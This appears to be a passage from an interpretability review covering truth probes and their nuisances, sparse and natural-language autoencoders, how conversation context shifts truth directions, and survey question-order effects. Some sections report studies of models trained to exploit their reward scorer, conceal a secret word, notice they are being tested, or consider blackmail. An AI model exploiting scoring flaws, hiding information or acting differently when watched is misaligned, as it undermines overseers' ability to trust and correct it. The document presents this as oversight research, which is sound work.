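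The forced answers raised the score on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. In role-play, much of the improvement came from the choice of token. For the probe fitted on bare statements, reading the end-of-turn token instead of the last token of the statement raised the AUROC under the character's prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the forced answers to the chat version raised its AUROC under the same prompt from 0.885 to about 0.976.

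The perfect scores on the three tests are weak evidence for the new probe, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its fitting set with these nuisances in mind. The role-play results are more informative because the fitting set contains no such characters. On role-play, the new probe averaged at least 0.900 in each of the three models, though in Gemma 3 27B it scored only 0.693 for one character, a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

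### Nuisances that nobody named

All of these methods require someone to think of the nuisance first. An edit that changes only the food opinion can't show that a service probe also responds to the length of the review. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing readouts against several concepts at once, and uses sentiment, subject area, voice and tense. This checks for more nuisances, but someone still has to choose the concepts in advance.

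A test for a named nuisance may also cover only one form of it. On Llama, the probe fitted on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt scored 0.032 on compliance but 0.901 under the character's prompt, where the true answer also goes against an instruction. This may be because breaking a rule about brackets is not much like stepping out of character. The same fitting data gave a compliance score of 0.989 in Gemma 3 27B but 0.355 in Gemma 4 31B, so passing the test in one model is weak evidence of passing it in another.

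In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests, with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990, but its AUROC was 0.171 under the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other nuisances they have not identified.

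## Do features found without labels also depend on the data?

To fit a probe, a researcher chooses a concept and labels examples of it, so the probe may also track something the researcher didn't think to control for. With other methods, the researcher starts with a neuron or a direction in the activations, finds the texts on which it has the highest values, and names it by looking for what those texts have in common. These methods don't need labelled examples, but the researcher still has to choose which texts to search.

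### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed early and clearly that this choice matters in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and recorded one final-layer activation for each sentence. The sentences with the highest values on the same neuron, number 221, differed between sources. The top Quora questions were about what a particular song means. The top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters were taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

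Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns weren't just imagined. However, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The top sentences for random directions also had a pattern 82% of the time, so a clear pattern is little evidence that a neuron stands for one concept. (The samples were small, with 25 to 33 sets of each kind.)

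Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two causes. First, each source covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of activation space. A linear classifier could tell most of the sources apart. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other and share a topic.

Suppose the neuron is the first coordinate, Quora questions lie around (0, 5), and Wikipedia passages lie around (0, −5). The Quora questions that activate the neuron most might lie near (2, 5), and the top Wikipedia passages near (2, −5). Each group has its own topic, but the groups are 10 units apart and may have nothing in common except the neuron's value of about 2.

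Pooling the sources would often hide the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest values from two sources, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten top sentences from one source would rank above all ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would include sentences from only one source.

Some directions did keep their meaning across sources, but a researcher can't recognise them from one source. Within a single source, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a given neuron's activation in 23% to 30% of cases. This happened in all four sources in 1.9% of cases, far more than chance would produce.

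### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to describe activations with a longer list of more specific features. For an activation h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z gives the strength of each feature, also called a latent, and σ is a function that sets most of these strengths to zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise the average of

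‖h − ĥ‖² + α L(z)

over a corpus of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many latents at once. (Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents.) Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate each latent most and writes a label for it.

The training corpus therefore affects which directions end up in the dictionary, and the inspected texts affect the label that each direction gets. In the BERT study nobody trained a dictionary, so only the labels could change.

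The corpus affects which features an autoencoder learns because the loss is an average over activations and the number of latents is fixed. Suppose a latent would reduce the error by 4 whenever a certain concept appears. If the concept appears in 1% of activations, the latent lowers the average loss by 0.04. If it appears in 0.01% of them, the latent lowers the loss by only 0.0004, which is less than the 0.001 from a latent that reduces the error by 0.1 on 1% of activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes this argument against training on broad corpora, and reports that autoencoders trained on medical text found more specific medical features than autoencoders of the same size trained on general text.

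Even a common concept can fail to get its own latent. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the corpus. One latent along the sum of their directions reconstructs the pair as well as two separate latents would, and the sparsity penalty is lower with one. A difference of means mixes concept and format in the same way when the two coincide in its fitting set.

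### Web text against chat text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how the training corpus affects autoencoders for a chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer with the same settings, including 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They put both corpora into the model's chat format.

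| Trained on | Variance explained on chat data | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat data | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each autoencoder did better on its own kind of text, but only by about six percentage points. The gap was much larger for the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues rebuilt this direction from the latents that differed most between the two kinds of instruction. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder to do better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder. This is expected from the argument about average loss, because harmful instructions are rare in web text.

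They also inspected the top three latents from each autoencoder on the same sample of chat data, so that only the autoencoder differed. All three latents from the chat autoencoder responded to the end of a request, two for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. Of the latents from the web-text autoencoder, one responded mostly to the end of the assistant's replies and another to line breaks, often in writing about chemistry.

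The training corpus mattered more than whether the autoencoder was trained on the chat model or its base version. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

This result comes from a single small model, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary trained on web text might have captured refusals too. They trained only one autoencoder for each combination of model and corpus, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

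### The random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if the direction that detects its feature and the direction that writes it back each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the matching direction of its partner.

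Two autoencoders trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. They were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Two autoencoders with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia autoencoders with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents.

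The unmatched latents may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared under another seed about 75% of the time on average. They used a smaller dictionary and compared latents only by the directions they write to the reconstruction, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 42%. Removing latents that almost never reappeared damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many of the unstable latents.

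The unstable latents also tended to lie in the same subspace across seeds, so different seeds seem to divide that subspace in different ways. For instance, in three dimensions, the coordinate axes span the same space as any other three perpendicular directions. One of those other directions could be (1, 1, 1)/√3, which has a cosine of only 0.58 with each axis and would count as unmatched.

If two autoencoders trained on different corpora share only 40% of their latents, the corpus may not be the cause, because changing the random seed can also change which latents are learned. A fair comparison needs several seeds per corpus to show how much dictionaries differ when the corpus is the same. This problem affects Kissane and colleagues' result less, because they measured how well each dictionary captured one given direction, and a second autoencoder trained on chat data also beat the web-text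 one. Their result still rests on only a handful of training runs.

The source of the training text may also affect stability. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues, which found that features were more stable across seeds when the text came from the model itself.

### One dictionary, different texts

A dictionary doesn't change after training, but a researcher still has to choose which of its latents represents a concept. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that show whether a question can be answered. They searched existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 with about 131,000 latents, using SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. The best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for ordinary probes.

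The results were uneven on other data. Several latents did well on equations that may contain an unknown variable. A few did well on questions about celebrities the model may not know, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on a set of yes/no questions.

At an earlier layer, the dictionary did contain good latents for the equations, the celebrities and the yes/no questions, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. Choosing a latent with labelled examples therefore makes the result depend on those examples, as it does when fitting a supervised probe.

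Fine-tuning can also change which latents respond to a given text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models with general text. These autoencoders still worked fairly well on chat data and on the chat versions of the models. The share of variance left unexplained rose by about 5% with the change of data and by another 2–3% with the change of model.

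Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents that responded most to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones in Gemma 2 2B, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five latents were on both lists, so a label written from the base model's activations may be wrong for the chat model. Part of this difference could come from the prompts, because Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break after the instruction.

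Labels are also limited because the texts that activate a latent don't show where it fails to respond. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes how a latent for mathematics can stay inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra latent activates instead, which avoids using two latents at once.

A clear label also doesn't show that the model learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. Most were simple, such as latents for a single token, so they probably reflect regularities in the text.

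### Descriptions in ordinary language

A newer kind of tool has no fixed dictionary and describes each activation in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, built at Anthropic. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, produces an activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction of the original activation.

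This objective is also an average over a corpus. About 95% of the corpus resembled the general text used to train language models, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. Before the main training, both copies learned from summaries written by another Claude model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these introduced unknown biases.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests that the training corpus limits an autoencoder that writes descriptions of activations less than it limits a sparse autoencoder. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, using documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text without these documents. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual habits,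 such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring system. The written descriptions mentioned that idea and sometimes named the Oxford study, because the verbalizer that wrote them started as a copy of the altered model and already had this knowledge in its weights. The choice of layer still mattered, since a verbalizer for a later layer did not mention the scoring system.

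Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the prompts and checked whether descriptions of the model's activations changed as expected. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the changes were within the noise.

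These checks show that the descriptions respond to the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not which part of that difference matters. One rewrite turned a chemistry question with four lettered options into a casual message from someone in a lab, which changed the format as well as the realism. The grader was designed to ignore descriptions that mention only the format, but a model might still represent "benchmark question" because of the lettered options, without expecting any consequences from being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes only that some internal state tracks the difference.

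Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. On a test of whether the model will commit blackmail, suspicion appeared more often in the model's responses than in the descriptions, apparently because 50 random tokens from a long response usually fell outside the relevant passage.

Individual claims in the descriptions need particular caution. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of a Qwen model's activations with false alternatives. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that the activation contained. But the result suggests that training rewards getting the gist right and does little to correct the details.

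More training doesn't necessarily make a verbalizer's descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained verbalizers for Qwen3-8B on web text and tested them on several tasks. All the scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating a passage from a book and for identifying the method behind a maths answer, although the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that these details contribute too little to reconstruction to be kept, much as a rare concept contributes too little to get a latent in a sparse autoencoder. None of these studies compares verbalizers trained on different corpora, so it's unclear how much the choice of text matters.

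For some purposes, researchers can avoid choosing a user prompt. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had been fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message. Because attention only covers the current and earlier tokens, the activations there are the same whatever the user writes, though they still depend on the system prompt and the chat template. This method can reveal something that training has built into a model, but it can't show how the model responds to a particular situation.

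## Can the context change the state itself?

The same readout applied to the same question can give a different reading when the preceding text changes. Lampinen and colleagues studied this by scoring the same questions before and after a conversation, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" and "No" were therefore correct equally often, so a direction could not succeed just by telling the two words apart.

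Some of the questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Their answers should not depend on the conversation. Others were specific to a conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

The researchers appended each answer to each question as if the model had given it, and read the activations at the "Yes" or "No" token. This gives a score for both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. They fitted a logistic probe on 90% of the generic questions and summarised its performance on other questions with a margin score:

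margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the incorrect one. The table shows invented scores for two questions about chakras, which some spiritual traditions describe as energy centres in the body.

| Question | Correct answer, before | Incorrect answer, before | Correct answer, after | Incorrect answer, after |
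|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can opening a chakra cure diabetes? | 2 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Are chakras missing from anatomy textbooks? | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Before the conversation, the margin is 4 + 3 = 7. Afterwards it is −4 + 1 = −3, although the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly, so a negative margin doesn't mean every question has flipped. Shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the margin, which is useful because one of the real conversations lowered the scores of both correct and incorrect answers.

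### Opposite day

In the simplest test, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow. In one, the model's scripted reply is that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. Over these few turns, the margin on new generic questions went from clearly positive to negative. A direction for ethical answers also flipped, and both results appeared in Qwen3 14B as well.

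This direction may never have measured factuality, since in ordinary chats the factual answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the fitting set, kept the labels based on the real facts, and refitted the direction. They used the new direction for the conversations that follow.

The refit addresses one alternative explanation, but the new direction was fitted on only two contexts. It may not work in a third, because a jointly fitted direction can be a sum of separate ones, as with the probes fitted on several kinds of truth.

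### Replayed, live and fictional conversations

The main experiment used two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published dialogue about machine consciousness. In the other, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After each conversation, the margin was negative for questions on the topic but roughly unchanged for generic questions.

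The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

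The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the "correct" answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The generic questions also look stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best on them, including in the long conversations. However, the pattern was similar in all the layers where they could read factuality reliably.

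They then held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages with small adjustments. The margin flipped again, so the effect doesn't depend on the replies being written by someone else.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

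Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. When the user asked for a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model supplied one, the margin barely moved. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model moved it more. The stories and conversations were different texts, so differences other than framing could also explain the gap.

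Model size may matter as well. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed somewhat weaker flips, and the 4-billion model showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering. They used a direction, read from the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be "Yes". Adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" in an empty prompt and after the consciousness conversation, but towards "No" after the chakras conversation. A steering method that works in short prompts can therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation. The test provides little evidence about the factuality direction itself, which is read from a different token.

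### When a premise should change the verdict

A score can correctly change with the context. Someone who learns that December falls in New York's winter should become more confident that New York's days are shortest in December. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used such pairs of premise and hypothesis to test whether truth probes respond sensibly to context. They placed the premise before the hypothesis and stated that the premise was either correct or incorrect.

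The table shows the average probability of truth that a difference-of-means probe for Llama-2-7B gave to hypotheses from school science questions. The probe was fitted on hypotheses without premises. With no premise, the average was 0.49.

| Text before the hypothesis | Premise supports the hypothesis | Premise contradicts the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| "[Premise] is correct" | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| "[Premise] is incorrect" | 0.54 | 0.46 |

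The first row shows sensible updating. The second is harder to judge, because a model has two defensible ways to treat a text that calls a true premise incorrect. If it accepts what the text says, a hypothesis that the premise supports should become no more likely than before. If it relies on its own knowledge of the premise, labelling the premise "correct" or "incorrect" should make no difference.

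Schouten and colleagues measure the error under each policy as a multiple of the premise effect, p(h; q⁺) − p(h), which is how much an affirmed premise changes the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose the probability is 0.50 without the premise, 0.70 after the affirmed premise and 0.45 after the denied one. The premise effect is then 0.20. The error under the first policy is 0, because the denial lowered the probability, as that policy requires. The error under the second is (0.70 − 0.45) / 0.20 = 1.25. For the probe in the table, the average errors were 0.20 and 1.28, so its scores were closer to the first policy, which treats the text as true.

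Under either policy, irrelevant text should not change the probability. When the researchers replaced the premise with random characters, the probability moved on average by 0.68 times the premise effect, and when they used an unrelated premise, it moved by 0.79 times. For a probe of the same type fitted on examples with premises, the figures were 0.51 and 0.61. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so they include random jitter. Some of the "unrelated" premises may also have been slightly relevant, since the dataset's creators had picked them as plausible distractors. But the random characters carry no information, so at least part of the sensitivity is an error.

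The truth direction also seems to affect how the model uses context. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of an affirmed premise towards the "false" end of the direction. Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that it contradicted became more probable.

### Three explanations of a flipped margin

The flips in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations have at least three possible explanations. The model may have updated what it represents as true, as it should after an informative premise. It may represent what someone in its current role would say. Or the direction may never have measured factuality, and the conversation only made this visible. The last two can both be right, since a direction that tracks the role doesn't measure factuality.

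Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, and the two-sided argument is their best evidence. Both speakers share the same dialogue apart from the latest message. If the model were weighing the evidence in the text, one more message should not keep reversing the result. The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, because a narrator does not have to endorse what happens in the story.

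Some of their other results don't distinguish a change of role from updating on new information. They appended an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin on chakra questions a good way back, though not above chance. The shift could be a change of role, but the correction is also new information, and a model that updates on text should respond to it. The flip in both replayed and live conversations is equally compatible with either explanation.

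Other work suggests that long conversations can change a model's role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a finding by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues that models drift along an "Assistant Axis" in their activations, especially when a conversation turns to the model's own nature. The consciousness dialogue is one such conversation. Measuring the model's position on this axis and the factuality margin at every turn would show whether they change together.

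*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a "truth" direction might track the reliability of the surrounding text. False statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking whether the text so far has been truthful. In Llama 3 8B, the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. After false sentences, adding the truth direction to the activations tended to make the correct ending more probable.

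This mechanism could explain why generic answers flipped on opposite day. It fits the longer conversations less well, because if the model had marked the whole text as unreliable, the answers to generic questions should have flipped along with the answers about chakras. Any such signal would have to be specific to a topic or a speaker.

A text may also change the direction that separates true from false answers for the claims it discusses. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models support or refute statements with and without a relevant text. For each statement, they took the difference between the activations for the true and false choices. The differences with and without the text were almost at right angles in early layers and closer in direction in the middle layers. Texts that contradicted the model's knowledge changed the direction more than texts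 that agreed with it, but the contradicting texts were also longer.

A question's contribution to the margin is the fitted direction multiplied by this kind of difference, so such a turn could affect one topic without affecting others. But if the fitted direction lay along the original difference, a turn of less than 90 degrees would shrink the margin without reversing it. Reversing it would take a larger turn, or a fitted direction that was already poorly aligned with that difference.

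### Playing a character without representing its claims as true

If truth scores simply followed the current role, any convincing character should change them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests this with ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For Darwin, for example, it compares false statements he would have accepted, such as one about the ether that supposedly carries light, with false statements on similar topics that he would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so a difference between their scores should reflect the character rather than the facts.

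With a system prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character in every test. For all 15 characters, the character's beliefs scored higher than the other falsehoods, relative to the model's scores without the prompt. But the shift was small, and the scores did not reach the range of true statements. Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life had a similarly limited effect.

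The probe was capable of registering a larger change. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, which made it misbehave broadly, false statements that excused or denied historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the average false score to the average true one. (They refitted the probe for the altered model, so this is not a test with a fixed direction.)

These results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues. One difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, where the model isn't making the claim. This probably doesn't fully explain the conflict, because they got similar results with statements in the assistant's turn. The contexts also differed in content, since character descriptions and lists of biographical facts contain little about the ether, while the chakras conversation contains repeated assertions about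 chakras.

A prompt can change what truth probes read just by asserting a claim, without giving the model a character to play. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts to convince Llama 3.3 70B of specific falsehoods, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. Except for the most absurd claims, truth probes mostly rated the false claim as true and the real fact as false, which looks like updating. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it or when an instruction told them to rely on common sense. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't produce genuine belief. However, a model that had accepted a claim from its prompt might also reasonably drop it when given a better argument.

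Slocum and colleagues also searched for a direction that separates true from false statements across many subjects, including falsehoods they had introduced. In Llama 3.1 8B, this direction still identified most of the introduced falsehoods. An ordinary truth probe can therefore misclassify a claim even when the activations contain information that distinguishes it from real facts. They caution that this information need not amount to disbelief, since introduced claims may differ from real facts in other ways.

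### An experiment to separate the explanations

In the chakras conversation, the text and the assistant's role favour the same answers, so updating and role-play predict the same flip. Separating these two explanations requires a conversation in which the evidence and the role favour different answers. The conversation should also use an invented claim, so that the model has no earlier knowledge of it.

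For example, a document in the conversation could report that a fictional clinic is open or closed, while the system prompt has the model play a manager who either always says it is open or always says it is closed. The researcher would then score "Yes" and "No" as replies to the question "Is the clinic open?"

| Document | Manager's answer | Higher score if the model updates on evidence | Higher score if the direction follows the role |
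|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Open | Closed | Yes | No |
| Closed | Open | No | Yes |
| Closed | Closed | No | No |

If the scores follow the manager, either the model no longer represents the evidence or the researcher is using the wrong direction to read it. To find out which, the researcher could fit a new direction on other invented facts under all four conditions, with labels taken from the documents, and test it on the clinic. Success would show that the activations still contain the information in the document, as Jayabahu's second probe did when the first ranked nearly every answer backwards.

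The new direction might only detect a copy of the document's wording, so the test should include questions that require a step of reasoning, such as whether a patient could be seen at the clinic tomorrow. It should also score the same claims in the user's turn and after an instruction to drop the role. If the original direction follows the manager only when the model speaks as the manager, role-play is the better explanation. If it follows the manager in all these settings, even though the new direction follows the document, it is a poor measure of what the model has taken from the text.

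## What has survey research learned about answers that depend on context?

Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to gather news for their home countries, and 37% said yes. Among other respondents, who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said yes to admitting Communist reporters. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the experiment in 1950, and Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*.

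Most respondents wanted Russia to admit American reporters, and the usual explanation is that, having said so, they felt it would be unfair to refuse Russian reporters the same right. The effect has lasted. In *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) asked about Russian journalists and found an increase of 25.5 percentage points, compared with 30 points in the earlier studies combined.

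The wording of a question also affects the answers. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated this experiment and the one on reporters in 36 samples for *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014). Of the thirteen effects they tested, ten replicated consistently, including these two.

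Some wording effects may occur because respondents understand the two wordings as different questions. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, support for spending on "assistance to the poor" is about one standard deviation higher than support for spending on "welfare". Peyton and colleagues cite evidence that people think the two names refer to different programmes, in which case both answers could be accurate.

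### Predicting an order effect

If fairness causes the effect, it should appear only where people already favour one of the two groups. Stark and colleagues tested this with a pair of questions from 1947 about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. In the original survey, support for allowing union spending fell from 23% to 16% when the question about businesses came first. Support for allowing business spending rose from 13% to 24% when the question about unions came first.

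Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 samples from ten countries. In four samples, respondents preferred unions, and support for businesses rose after the question about unions. In Denmark and Taiwan, respondents preferred businesses, and support for unions rose after the question about businesses. Four other samples showed no clear preference and no detectable order effect. Iceland did not fit the prediction. Respondents there preferred businesses, but when each question came second, support for unions stayed the same and support for businesses rose. The prediction was that support for unions would rise and support for businesses would fall.

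A second prediction, about the order of questions on abortion, also failed. In 1979, 61% of Americans supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, but only 48% did so after a question about a serious defect in the baby. Perhaps respondents took the question about the married woman to exclude birth defects, or perhaps her reason seemed weaker after they had just considered a stronger one. Under either explanation, the effect should appear only if people find a birth defect the more compelling reason. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where the two reasons had about equal support, the effect still appeared, at 3 to 11 points. This doesn't fully rule out the second explanation, because people who would allow abortion in both cases may still find one reason stronger, but it shows that researchers can reproduce an order effect without knowing its cause.

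### Happiness with dating and with life

An earlier question can also change how strongly two answers correlate. In *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) asked 180 students how happy they were with their dating and with life in general. One group got the general question first, and another got the dating question first. A third group also got the dating question first, but with an introduction that presented both questions together as being about areas of life that may matter for well-being. In a second experiment, they asked another 180 students how often they went on dates. The table shows how the answers about dating correlated with general happiness.

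| Order of the questions | Happiness with dating | Dates per month |
|---|---|---|
| General question first | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Dating question first | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Dating question first, shared introduction | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Strack and colleagues argue that the dating question brings dating to mind, so students give it more weight when they judge their lives. The shared introduction makes the two questions part of one conversation, in which people avoid repeating themselves. Someone who has just answered "How is your wife?" will probably take "And how is your family?" to mean the children. In the second experiment, the number of dates was on a different scale, so students were not simply copying their first answer.

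The average ratings did not change significantly in either experiment. The correlation can change while the average stays the same. Suppose, for example, that two students judge their lives by averaging their happiness with dating, studies and friends.

| Student | Dating | Studies | Friends | Equal weights | Dating counted twice | Dating left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7.5 | 6 |
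| B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |

The two students' average is 6 in every case, but the gap between them grows from 2 to 3 when they count dating twice and disappears when they leave it out. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the order of the questions made no difference.

Asking about a specific subject first can shift the average answer to a general question when most people feel the same way about that subject, as with marriage. In a survey by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, 52% of married respondents called themselves very happy with life when that question came first, but only 38% did after a question about their marriage. The General Social Survey showed the opposite effect. Figures in Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* imply that asking about marriage first raised the share from about 34% to 42%.

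Strack and colleagues could explain this conflict if respondents saw the two questions as connected in one survey and separate in the other. This explanation is after the fact because neither survey varied how connected the questions seemed. In *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, Schwarz, Strack and Mai later applied the same conversational analysis to questions about marriage.

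### Four stages of answering

Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divided the process of answering into four stages, and Smith classifies the known order effects by stage. In the first stage, respondents interpret the question. For example, people asked what kind of car they own are more likely to name a model than to say "a van" if they have just answered several questions about the brands of their household appliances.

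Respondents then retrieve relevant memories. People report more crimes against themselves if the interviewer has already asked for their opinions about crime. They may remember more, but they might also be moving older crimes into the period in question or exaggerating to be helpful, so the higher count is not necessarily more accurate.

In the third stage, respondents combine what they have retrieved into a judgement. An earlier question can supply a standard of comparison here, as in the second explanation of the abortion result. Finally, they choose a response by fitting the judgement to the available options, sometimes editing it to look consistent or make a good impression. The fairness effect could arise at this stage or earlier, while respondents are still making up their minds.

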